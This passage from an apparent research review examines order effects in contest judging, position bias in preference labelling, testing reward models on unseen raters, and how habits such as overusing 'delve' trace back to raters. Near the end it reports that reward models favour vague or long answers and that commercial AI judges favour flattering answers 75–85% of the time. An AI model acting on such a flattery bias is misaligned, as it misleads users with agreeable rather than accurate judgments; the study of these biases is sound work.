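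The lottery shows that a musician's slot affects the result, but it doesn't show that the jury causes the effect. The first musician of the evening may be more nervous, and the orchestra may relax as the evening goes on. All the finalists also play the same unpublished concerto, which the jury hears for the first time on the opening night.

Ginsburgh and Van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the lottery to study what happened to the pianists afterwards. Pianists who rank high go on to more success, but they may simply be better pianists. The draw offers a way to separate the two explanations, because it affects rank but has nothing to do with ability:

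effect of one place = difference in later success between slots / difference in average rank between slots

Suppose pianists with bad slots finish two places lower than those with good slots and later make four fewer recordings. Since the two groups are equally talented, finishing one place higher leads to about two more recordings. The working-paper version, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?*, uses data from eleven contests and reports that high scores increase later success, so the draw for slots can affect part of a pianist's career.

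This method assumes that a pianist's slot in the playing order affects their career only through the ranking. If nerves make the first pianist play worse, critics and agents in the hall hear it too, and some of the harm to that pianist's career would have happened without any ranking. The eleven finals also had only 132 places in total, so any estimate of how much the ranking affects a career is likely to be imprecise.

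### Late songs and late skaters

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with position, both in years when juries marked all the songs at the end and in years when they marked each song straight away. Ratings also rose with position in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges mark each skater immediately. These results count against the explanation that judges favour late performers because they remember them best, since immediate marking should then have weakened the effect.

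Dean's *Important Eurovision research* quotes a newspaper summary of the results for 1957 to 2003, in which the first act had a 6% chance of winning and the last act 13%. If these are simple win rates, they amount to about three wins for the first act and six for the last in 47 contests, a difference that could easily be luck. The steady rise in ratings is better evidence because it uses every contestant. In Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, Bruine de Bruin cautions that the pattern doesn't mean judges are doing their jobs badly, since contestants may perform differently when they go later.

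### Three ways order can change a mark

An order effect can arise in at least three ways. Write the mark for the item in position t as

mark(t) = a(t)·q(t) + s(t) + k·q(t − 1) + noise

where q is quality, measured from the average, so that it is negative for a poor item.

- Drift is a change in s(t), the judge's severity, over a session. It raises or lowers the marks of good and bad items alike.
- Contrast and pull are effects of the previous item. If k is negative, a performance looks worse after a good one (contrast). If k is positive, the previous performance pulls the mark towards its own level, which psychologists call assimilation.
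- Saving high marks is a change in a(t), the judge's scale use. A judge who doesn't yet know how good the field is keeps early marks near the middle.

Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges avoid extreme marks until they have learned which performances deserve which marks. Going early therefore hurts good performers and helps bad ones. Suppose judges multiply a performer's distance from the average by a(t), which is 0.5 for the first item and 1 by the tenth. If they go first, performers two points above or below average are marked only one point above or below it.

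Saving high marks for later acts can explain why early acts seldom win, but it can't by itself explain why average ratings rise, since good early acts would lose as much as bad ones gain. A rise in the average suggests drift or better performances later.

These three order effects influence preference labels differently. Drift in severity cancels out when a rater compares two answers side by side. A rater who is still learning the scale might choose "slightly better" more often at the start, which matters if the developer discards weak preferences, as Anthropic did. Contrast could make a decent answer look poor beside an excellent one, but this mostly exaggerates the gap between them, and a choice records only which answer is better.

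### Gymnasts and divers who follow someone good

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that a gymnast's mark at the 2004 Olympics depended on the previous gymnast's mark. In laboratory studies with students and experienced judges, participants who noticed similarities between two performers moved the second mark towards the first, and those who noticed differences moved it away.

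Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, report that Olympic gymnasts' scores were pulled toward the previous gymnast's score, with a partial correlation of 0.31. That is about 10% of the variance left after accounting for the order of appearance. But the order was not random. Unkelbach and Memmert mention that coaches save their best gymnast for last, so neighbours in the order tend to have similar ability and would get similar marks even from a judge with no memory of earlier routines. Damisch and colleagues adjusted for position, which removes a steady rise in ability but may leave smaller clusters of similar gymnasts.

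Synchronized diving avoids this problem because a computer draws the order. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, collected 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Olympic finals, where eight pairs dive in each round and eleven judges score each dive. Within each round, pairs scored lower after a good dive, which is a contrast rather than a pull toward the previous score. Over whole events, the correlations between a judge's successive scores were positive, from 0.04 to 0.29, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so high scores cluster early and low scores late.

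The contrast also needs a correction, because the pair that dives after the best of eight must be worse, even if the judges are perfect. In a random order of eight, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, between neighbouring scores. Kramer's stated test, whether the confidence interval excludes zero, is therefore too easy to pass. The pairs also keep the same order in every round, so the 3,872 scores contain only 56 different cases of one pair following another within a round. Averaging over eleven judges of the same dives doesn't add new cases. The diving data are therefore good evidence against a strong pull but weak evidence for contrast.

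### Contests where order made little difference

Kramer also cites Rotthoff's analysis of the 2009 World Artistic Gymnastics Championships, which found no effect of one gymnast's score on the next gymnast's, although later gymnasts scored higher overall.

In *Start order and medal outcomes*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) studied men's apparatus finals at three Olympics and nine World Championships. Start order had no significant correlation with rank or medals except on the pommel horse, where gymnasts in the second half of the order got higher execution scores and won more medals. That result may be chance, because six independent tests, one for each men's apparatus, would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. The study could also have missed weak correlations, since twelve finals of eight gymnasts give only about 96 results per apparatus. That is enough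 to detect a correlation of 0.28 about 80% of the time, but it would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.

Going first can even help. In the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, judges taste the dishes without knowing who made them. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted. Performance nerves can't be the reason, because the judges are assessing dishes rather than live performances, but appetite might be.

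The direction of the effect therefore varies between contests, so a developer who wanted to correct for it would have to measure it on the actual task rather than assume that late items always benefit.

### Essay markers

Essays are closer to AI answers, because the text is the same wherever it comes in the order. Zhao and colleagues studied an English exam in a Chinese province in 2011. Over five days, 88 raters gave 67,500 essays 146,727 scores on a 20-point scale. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each one independently.

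For each score, the researchers calculated the share of the rater's previous nine scores that fell in the top band (16 to 20). Raters gave higher scores after a run of high scores. This effect was weaker among more experienced raters, more lenient raters, and raters whose scores less often needed a third opinion.

Drift in a rater's leniency could produce the same pattern. If a rater is generous on Tuesday and strict on Wednesday, high marks will follow high marks all Tuesday, even if no essay influences the next one's mark. The researchers' model includes a term for each rater's constant leniency, but that term can't account for changes from day to day. A cleaner test would replace the rater's own previous marks with other raters' marks for the same essays, which reflect the essays' quality but not this rater's mood.

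Earlier experiments on essays mostly found contrast. In one that Zhao and colleagues describe, college students gave mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Most of these experiments used untrained raters and few essays. Studies of professional markers in large exams have instead found a pull toward the previous score, and in one of them the pull was weaker when more time passed between ratings. Developers whose raters work quickly through hundreds of similar comparisons might expect results closer to those for professional markers, but those studies looked at scores, so they don't show whether one choice influences the next.

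### Which answer comes first

When two answers are compared, order also includes which answer appears first on the screen. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) built a set of Chinese preference data with 29 professional annotators and the language model GPT-4o as an AI judge. The annotators had no significant preference for either position, but GPT-4o generally favoured answers that came later, despite instructions to avoid position bias.

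The comparison isn't exact, because the people compared three answers at a time and GPT-4o compared two. The human raters also worked under unusually strict conditions: each had a degree and completed about 40 comparisons a day, and several teams checked their work. Crowdworkers who are paid for each comparison may be influenced more by position. Wen and colleagues describe both groups' biases as not very pronounced overall.

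Awuni and colleagues' AI judges changed 55% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. A judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would change its verdict on half the pairs. If every verdict had to name a winner, 55% is too high for random inconsistency alone, so at least some of the judges must have favored one position. Those were close contests between fairly small models, so the figure probably overstates the problem for stronger judges and clearer differences.

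Position bias does the most damage when position correlates with another feature of the answers. If a developer always shows the new model's answer second, and raters give the second answer a bonus of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the new model will win 55% of comparisons between equally good answers. The reward model isn't given the answers' positions, so it can learn to treat the new model's style as a mark of quality. If the order is random, the bonus is unrelated to style and averages out over many comparisons.

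### Randomizing and swapping the order

Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, consider order effects and similar biases in gymnastics reasonably small, partly because panels average their marks. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but everyone on a panel watches the same running order. If all of them give a late performance a bonus of 0.2, the average bonus is 0.2 however many judges there are. Drawing lots for the running order doesn't reduce the bonus either. As Bruine de Bruin points out, it only gives every contestant the same chance of getting it.

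Preference labelling allows a better arrangement, because developers can show the same two answers to different people in different orders. Take the same bonus of 0.2 for the second answer. It biases the measured gap between A and B by +0.2 if A comes second and −0.2 if A comes first. With four raters, the result depends on how the developer assigns the orders:

| Plan for four raters | Average bias | Standard deviation of the position error |
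|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees A second | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each rater gets an independent random order | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two raters see each order | 0 | 0 |
| Every rater sees both orders | 0 | 0 |

The 0.1 in the second row is 0.2/√4. With 100 raters it would fall to 0.02.

The last two rows are exact for scores but only approximate for choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula is nonlinear. Suppose A is better by 1. With a position bonus of 0.2, A wins 76.9% of the time in one order and 69.0% in the other, for an average of 72.9% instead of the correct 73.1%. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.99. With a bonus of 1, the learned gap would be 0.80. Swapping therefore makes a strongly biased rater look less decisive, but it can't reverse the ranking.

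Showing the two orders of a pair to different raters is usually a better use of money than showing both to one rater. It costs the same and adds a second person's tastes, which raises the effective number of raters. A rater who sees both orders may also recognize the pair and repeat the earlier choice, including any bias in it. However, asking one rater twice cancels that person's own position bias, which may differ from another rater's. An AI judge with no record of its first verdict can easily judge both orders, which takes only extra computing time.

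Longer lists are harder to balance. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine answers to a prompt, and nine answers have 362,880 possible orders. Nine rotations of one list put every answer in every position once, but they keep the same neighbours together, so an answer that comes right after an excellent one does so in eight of the nine lists. A new random order for each rater balances both position and neighbours on average.

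### Raters under strain

A rater's condition can also change over a session or months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to prefer soothing answers, which validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally and delay practical advice. Swapping the order of the answers would not remove this preference, because a strained rater would pick the soothing answer in either position. Shuffling the prompts would spread the strain more evenly over topics but leave its average effect in the data.

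The worked example uses illustrative inputs. It assumes that strain affects 20% of labels and makes the soothing answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases. The soothing answer's overall vote share then rises from 50% to 53%, and the score gap grows by 0.12. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the soothing answer by about 3.3.

The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts and sample five answers to each. Fifty prompts each would cover trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Researchers would measure features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validation to advice. If the hypothesis is right, the soothing style will be strongest on distressing prompts and close to normal on neutral ones. A developer could also produce that pattern on purpose by training a model to be gentle with people in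 distress.

The pilot plan uses three training stages of one openly available model, Tülu 3 8B. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for the preference-training stage, so the pilot can't show how strain affects human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of whether their measurements work, and say that finding the cause would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

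The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Rating companies' existing records could show whether the two rise together, but raters with more exposure may also have different tasks or more experience. To separate these explanations, a developer could randomly assign half the raters to start with answers to distressing prompts and half to start with neutral ones, then have everyone judge the same set of comparisons. A difference on the shared set would show a short-term effect of exposure. Detecting strain that builds up over months would take a longer experiment, with ethical review and support for the raters.

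## Testing reward models on raters they have not seen

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If the same raters made those comparisons, a model that has learned their habits will predict them well, and the developer may mistake this for good judgment. A stricter test also keeps some raters out of training entirely. The developer measures accuracy on new comparisons by the training raters, then on comparisons by the held-out raters. The drop in accuracy estimates how much the model relied on its raters' habits instead of the task. Barreto and colleagues call the ability to predict new choices by the training raters intra-user generalization, and the ability to predict choices by new raters inter-user generalization.

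If the held-out raters also judged harder prompts, accuracy would drop for that reason too. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) avoids the problem by splitting the data by rater and by prompt:

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters used in training | Training set | Validation set |
| New raters | Calibration set | Test set |

Both sets in the last column contain new prompts, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from the raters.

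Even a harmful quirk may lower accuracy only slightly on new raters. Suppose that people in general don't care about length, but the earlier pool has a tilt of 0.138 towards it. When two equally good answers differ by one unit of length, the reward model always scores the longer one higher. The training raters pick that answer 53.4% of the time and new raters 50%, so accuracy drops by 3.4 percentage points. On pairs where one answer is clearly better, the tilt doesn't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy hardly drops. Yet the same tilt can lengthen a language model's answers by 1.38 standard deviations when β is 0.1.

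### Question writers in older datasets

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested models on examples from writers whose work had been left out of training. They used three datasets of questions or sentences that crowdworkers wrote to test language understanding. A few people wrote much of the material, and one wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of questions based on scientific facts.

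Including the writer's identity with each example raised the language model BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. On the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, it rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that rise could be chance because there were fewer test examples. BERT could also identify prolific writers from their text. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for CommonsenseQA's five most prolific writers.

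The researchers then held out five groups of less active writers in turn and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. The largest drop is based on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

Some writers may write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out each of the busiest writers, then moved 10–30% of that writer's examples into the training data. If the questions were only harder, this shouldn't help much. But accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed on MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few people. The model may have learned a writer's favourite topics as well as their phrasing, but either way its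 accuracy depended on having seen that writer's examples.

These people wrote examples, whereas raters choose between answers that a model wrote. A sentence reveals much more about its author than a single choice reveals about a rater, so the effect is probably weaker in preference data. The risk is higher when raters also write the prompts, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022. A reward model could then learn to recognize the prompts of a worker who wrote many of them and apply that worker's tastes. This would make it more accurate on that worker's new comparisons, but not on those of a rater it wasn't trained on.

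### InstructGPT's five groups

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided InstructGPT's contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on those of the fifth. They held out each group in turn and repeated the process with three random seeds. The reward models predicted 69.6% (± 0.9) of choices by contractors in the held-out groups, compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for contractors in the training groups.

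The researchers call the 2.8-point drop in accuracy small and cite it as further evidence that InstructGPT hadn't simply overfitted to the preferences of its training contractors. The drop is an eighth of the reward models' 22.4-point advantage over guessing. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a new contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor's choices would have. The researchers held out each group of contractors in turn, so one unusually unpredictable group can't explain the drop.

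But a drop of 2.8 points is not small compared with the 3.4 points in the length example, which applied only to evenly matched answers. OpenAI's figure is an average over all pairs, including those with a clear winner, so the reward models would need larger tilts, or several at once, to produce it. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the 72.4% was measured on new comparisons or on those used in training. If it was measured on the training comparisons, some of the drop comes from ordinary memorization rather than from who the raters were.

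OpenAI's other check used a separate group of contractors, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did. The new group came from the same vendors but hadn't taken the screening test, which makes them somewhat more independent. However, they judged the finished language models rather than the reward model. In a direct comparison, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and with a preference that large, a quirk that affects only close choices could easily go unnoticed.

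### The same test on public data

Two papers on personalized reward models, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), also tested an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices. Both papers split the raters in each of two datasets into equal halves, trained on one half and tested on both, and repeated this with 20 random splits. One dataset, PRISM, had about 640 raters per half. The other, in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, had 20.

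| Data | Source | Accuracy on training raters | Accuracy on held-out raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per training rater | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per training rater | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 67.8% |

Only Bose and colleagues found a drop, of three points on PRISM, and at least part of it probably doesn't come from learning the training raters' quirks. They also tested an existing reward model that they hadn't fitted to either half, and its accuracy was 1.5 points lower on the held-out half. That gap must come from chance or some other difference between the halves. When Cai and colleagues tested two existing reward models in the same way, the gaps were 0.4 points or less.

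With 640 raters, individual quirks largely average out, so the PRISM result is unsurprising. The Reddit result is more informative because it comes from only 20 training raters. But Bose and colleagues trained just one linear layer on top of an existing reward model, and Cai and colleagues used a similar setup. A reward model trained more extensively, like OpenAI's, could learn more of its raters' quirks.

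Average accuracy can also hide low accuracy for some users. Cai and colleagues' own personalized method was about 65% accurate on PRISM overall, but only 38% accurate for the tenth of users it predicted worst. That is worse than guessing, but chance may explain much of it, because each user had only about three conversations in the test data. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

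### Predicting new raters from demographics

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict a new rater's choices from their age, gender, race and education. The data were about 147,000 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were, given by 2,614 people in the United States. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. They split the data once by text and once by rater.

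When the same raters appeared in training and testing, adding their demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and adding an ID number for each rater improved them much more. For unseen raters, adding demographics barely improved the predictions over using the text alone.

The gains in the first split came mainly from raters with a combination of attributes that no other rater shared, so the demographic description identified each of them individually. Raters with common profiles showed no consistent gain. If Orlikowski and colleagues had split the data only by text, the model would have appeared to have learned how groups differ, when it had mostly learned how particular people rate.

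Groups do still differ. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) used the same sentiment data and found that White raters agreed with the majority label slightly more than Black raters did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. The gap was statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation among individuals. A gap like that can bias a dataset against a group, yet it is very little help in predicting how any one member will rate. A developer who balances a pool by demographics therefore can't assume that its raters share the tastes of the eventual users.

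### Benchmarks that score models user by user

Some newer benchmarks test whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports results on personalized subsets of PRISM and Chatbot Arena. An ordinary fine-tuned reward model scored 63.3% on PRISM with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. On Chatbot Arena, the smaller model scored 67.2% and the larger one 71.1%. We would expect the PRISM result if most of the remaining errors came from noise or differences between users, since a larger model can't remove either without learning about the individual user.

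*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these requirements and another that avoided them. A reward model was correct if it scored the first one higher. The highest accuracy in any subject was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash itself on lifestyle questions. Larger models weren't reliably better, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than its 7-billion-parameter version on all three subjects.

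Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalization, but in their main test the models received no information about the user. The models could do better than chance only because users often want what most people want, or because the preferred answers were better in general. The paper says the answers differed only in how well they suited the user, but human checkers rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

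In another test, the models became less accurate when given the user's past questions. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. The benchmark therefore measures how well a general standard serves individuals and whether a model can use information about them. It doesn't measure whether a reward model has learned the quirks of the raters it was trained on.

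### When held-out raters share the same quirks

If a developer holds out some of its own raters, it has still recruited, screened and instructed them in the same way as the others. The test can detect only how far the training raters' average affinity differs from μ, the average among everyone recruited this way. If μ is biased, the held-out raters have the same bias, and a reward model that learns it predicts their choices better. Similarly, comparing judges' marks for compatriots couldn't detect favouritism shared by the whole panel.

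InstructGPT's hedging may be a quirk that testing on unseen raters would miss. If OpenAI's instruction to reward humility led all five groups of raters to reward hedging too much, a reward model that learned the habit from four groups would have predicted the fifth group's choices correctly. OpenAI also chose contractors who agreed with its researchers, which could hide other quirks in the same way.

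A stronger test would use two pools that different organizations had recruited, screened and instructed, with both pools labelling the same pairs. The developer would train one reward model on each pool, then test both models on held-out raters from each. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Held-out raters from pool A | Held-out raters from pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on pool A | 70% | 65% |
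| Model trained on pool B | 66% | 71% |

The models average 70.5% on their own pools and 65.5% on the other pool. Each pool counts once in each average, so the five-point difference can't be due to one pool being easier to predict. It must come from something the models learned about their own pools. That could still be a difference in values between the pools, so the developer would need to look at the pairs on which the models disagree. To learn whether recruitment or instructions caused the difference, the developer could give different instructions to two groups from the same vendor.

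### A partial test with experts and crowdworkers

No published study appears to have run this full test on reward models. The closest is *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which uses the MultiPref dataset, where two screened experts and two crowdworkers labelled every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha considers this a minimum, because pairs on which raters agree are likely to be easier.

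However, chance could produce the same figure even if experts and crowdworkers didn't differ. Suppose all four raters came from one population and each had an 82% chance of picking the more popular answer. When the raters within each pair agreed with each other, the two pairs would still choose opposite answers about 9% of the time. Jha could estimate this baseline from the existing labels by putting one expert and one crowdworker in each pair, but the paper doesn't report it.

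Ranking six language models by the experts' labels and by the crowdworkers' labels gave the same order, but Jha warns that this is not very reassuring. By the paper's estimate, changing the pool had a 28% chance of changing the ranking, and the chance would be 86% with ten models spread over the same range of scores.

Jha also compared the labels with the verdicts of three AI judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This may be because the judges were trained mostly on preference data from crowdworkers, though Jha didn't test this. If so, one pool's habits have spread to models that other people now use as judges. But the crowdworkers may also have been more consistent. The two experts labeled half the pairs differently, and inconsistent labels are harder for any judge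 to match.

Jha expects disagreements between pools to affect reward models too, but didn't train any reward models. Researchers could run a first version of the stronger test on MultiPref by fitting one reward model to the experts' labels and another to the crowdworkers'. Both groups worked on the same project, so the test wouldn't detect habits that came from the project's design.

Few other datasets would allow even this limited test. Jha had to rule out PRISM, because no two people rated the same item, and HelpSteer2, because it doesn't identify its raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset developers publish each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and document how they recruited and selected raters and assigned their work. With that information, outside researchers could hold out raters by vendor or by screening method instead of at random.

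## Tracing a model's habit back to its raters or graders

A test on held-out raters gives one figure for all of a pool's habits together. It doesn't identify the habits or show whether they reached the language model. Some researchers have therefore started with a habit that readers had noticed and looked for its source.

Investigators first need to show that the habit is real. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that recurs with little need for it in context, and recommends comparing a model's text with other text written for similar purposes and readers.

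### "Delve" and other overused words

Scientific abstracts make a good comparison because millions of them predate chatbots. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They looked for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than people did in abstracts for the same papers. They found 21, including "intricate", "underscores" and several forms of "delve". "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

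The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model probably didn't copy their frequency from its training text. Juzek and Ward then measured how unpredictable the abstracts were for two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For the base version, ChatGPT's abstracts were about as unpredictable as human ones (1.633 against 1.616 on their scale). For the chat version, they were less unpredictable than human ones (0.886 against 1.051). This suggests that the preference for such text arises after the initial training. But the chat version was trained on example answers as well as raters' choices, and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than these words.

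To test directly whether raters prefer the overused words, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the words and the other with none. In the 607 ratings that passed quality checks, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.174).

In half of the pairs, the first sentence of one abstract contained "delve", and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the other half, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. If so, the experiment came too late to show what raters thought before the word became notorious. The instruction to use certain words may also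 have made the abstracts worse. For example, "surpasses" fits badly in an abstract that makes no comparison.

The second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), first compared the base version of a small Llama 3.2 model with the version Meta had trained further, partly on preferences. Each version read the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and wrote a continuation. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the trained one, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

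For the new experiment, the trained model wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords, this time with no instructions about which words to use. Juzek and Ward discarded any abstract that contained one of the original 21 words, including "delve". They scored the rest by how many words from the new list they contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen most. They then chose 30 pairs of abstracts with similar lengths but very different scores.

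The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and excluded 187 for failing attention checks, answering too fast or stopping early. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings.

### Why the two experiments differ

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Without the pairs that open with "delve", the first experiment found a preference of about 52%, close to the second experiment's result. But the remaining pairs had only about 300 ratings, and a sample that small would detect a true preference of 52.4% only about one time in eight.

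The second result is also weaker than its reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. That test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although 213 people judged the same 30 pairs. The paper also reports a regression that allows for this repetition, but it tests whether the share of choices differs from zero rather than from one half, which would be an even split. The regression's standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56%, which includes an even split.

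"Nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, also complicates the findings. When the high-scoring abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and think the word may have stood out, as "delve" had. Neither experiment shows that people like "delve", since participants in the first disliked it and the second didn't include it.

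Even if the 52.4% figure is right, it seems too small to explain the whole habit. Training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured wording by about 2.6, according to the earlier amplification calculation, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences than these participants, or other parts of the training may have contributed.

Comparing a base model with its trained version can show when a habit appeared, but not whose taste caused it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.62 em dashes per thousand words in GPT-4.1's writing and none in that of Meta's Llama models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words, so further training removed a small habit. The paper attributes such differences to RLHF and describes the raters as disproportionately technical people who like structured prose, but it doesn't measure any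 rater's taste. Llama could also have lost the habit through training on example answers written without dashes.

### The explanation by nationality or dialect

A popular explanation for why models overuse "delve" is that AI companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. In their first study, Juzek and Ward checked texts from different varieties of English and found no sign that the overused words were especially common in any of them. The check is weak for rare words, because most varieties are represented by only about a million words of text. At its 2020 frequency in PubMed, "delve" would appear about once in every two million words.

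Neither experiment tested the explanation. The first used only people in India, and the second used people from many countries but didn't compare countries or include a group from, say, Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward say that raters' age or the rating task could be responsible instead. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular before chatbots. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may also take a scholarly word as a sign of quality, whatever dialect they speak. To separate these explanations, researchers would need people from several countries, matched for age, to judge the same pairs with and without time pressure.

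Evidence from other languages doesn't settle the question either. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared model and human continuations of 100,000 texts per language. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), models overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. A quirk of Nigerian English wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But a model that learns a preference from mostly English data might carry it into other languages through equivalent words, so English-speaking raters could still be the source.

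### Reward models and five features of style

Unlike the "delve" studies, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models. It used four public ones, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. The reward models compared the two rewrites, because GPT-4o may polish any text it rewrites and the polish would then be in both. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid workers in the United States and Britain for most features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves.

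The reward models scored the longer answer higher on 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it on 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher on 47.5% of pairs, slightly under half, but people chose it on only 20.9%. They scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, well above the human rate. They favoured lists on 89.5% of pairs, and people also strongly favoured lists. On flattery, the reward models chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, but three commercial AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

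Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noisy human votes. On length, all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, or 16%. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, though this comparison is rough because people could also declare a tie. The difference in overall rates, 60.1% against 33.7%, is better evidence because random errors on individual pairs tend to average out.

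To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Both imbalances could teach a reward model to favour the feature and, as in the earlier example about length, even the small one for jargon could make the model favour jargon whenever two answers were otherwise equal.

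However, the imbalance doesn't explain most of the gap between reward models and people. Lists had the largest imbalance, yet the reward models and people agreed on lists. For length, vagueness and flattery, the correlation between the feature and the preferred answer was about the same in the training data as in the new human judgments, so the training labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favor long or vague answers more than people do. Jargon fits the proposed explanation best, but ordinary answers with technical terms may also be more accurate, and the raters may have been rewarding accuracy.

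The people who judged the test pairs weren't the people whose choices trained the reward models. The original raters may have liked jargon more than the new ones did, in which case the reward models learned their taste correctly. Or the reward models may have exaggerated a taste that both groups share. Telling these explanations apart would require having the original raters judge the test pairs.

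### Repair by counterexample

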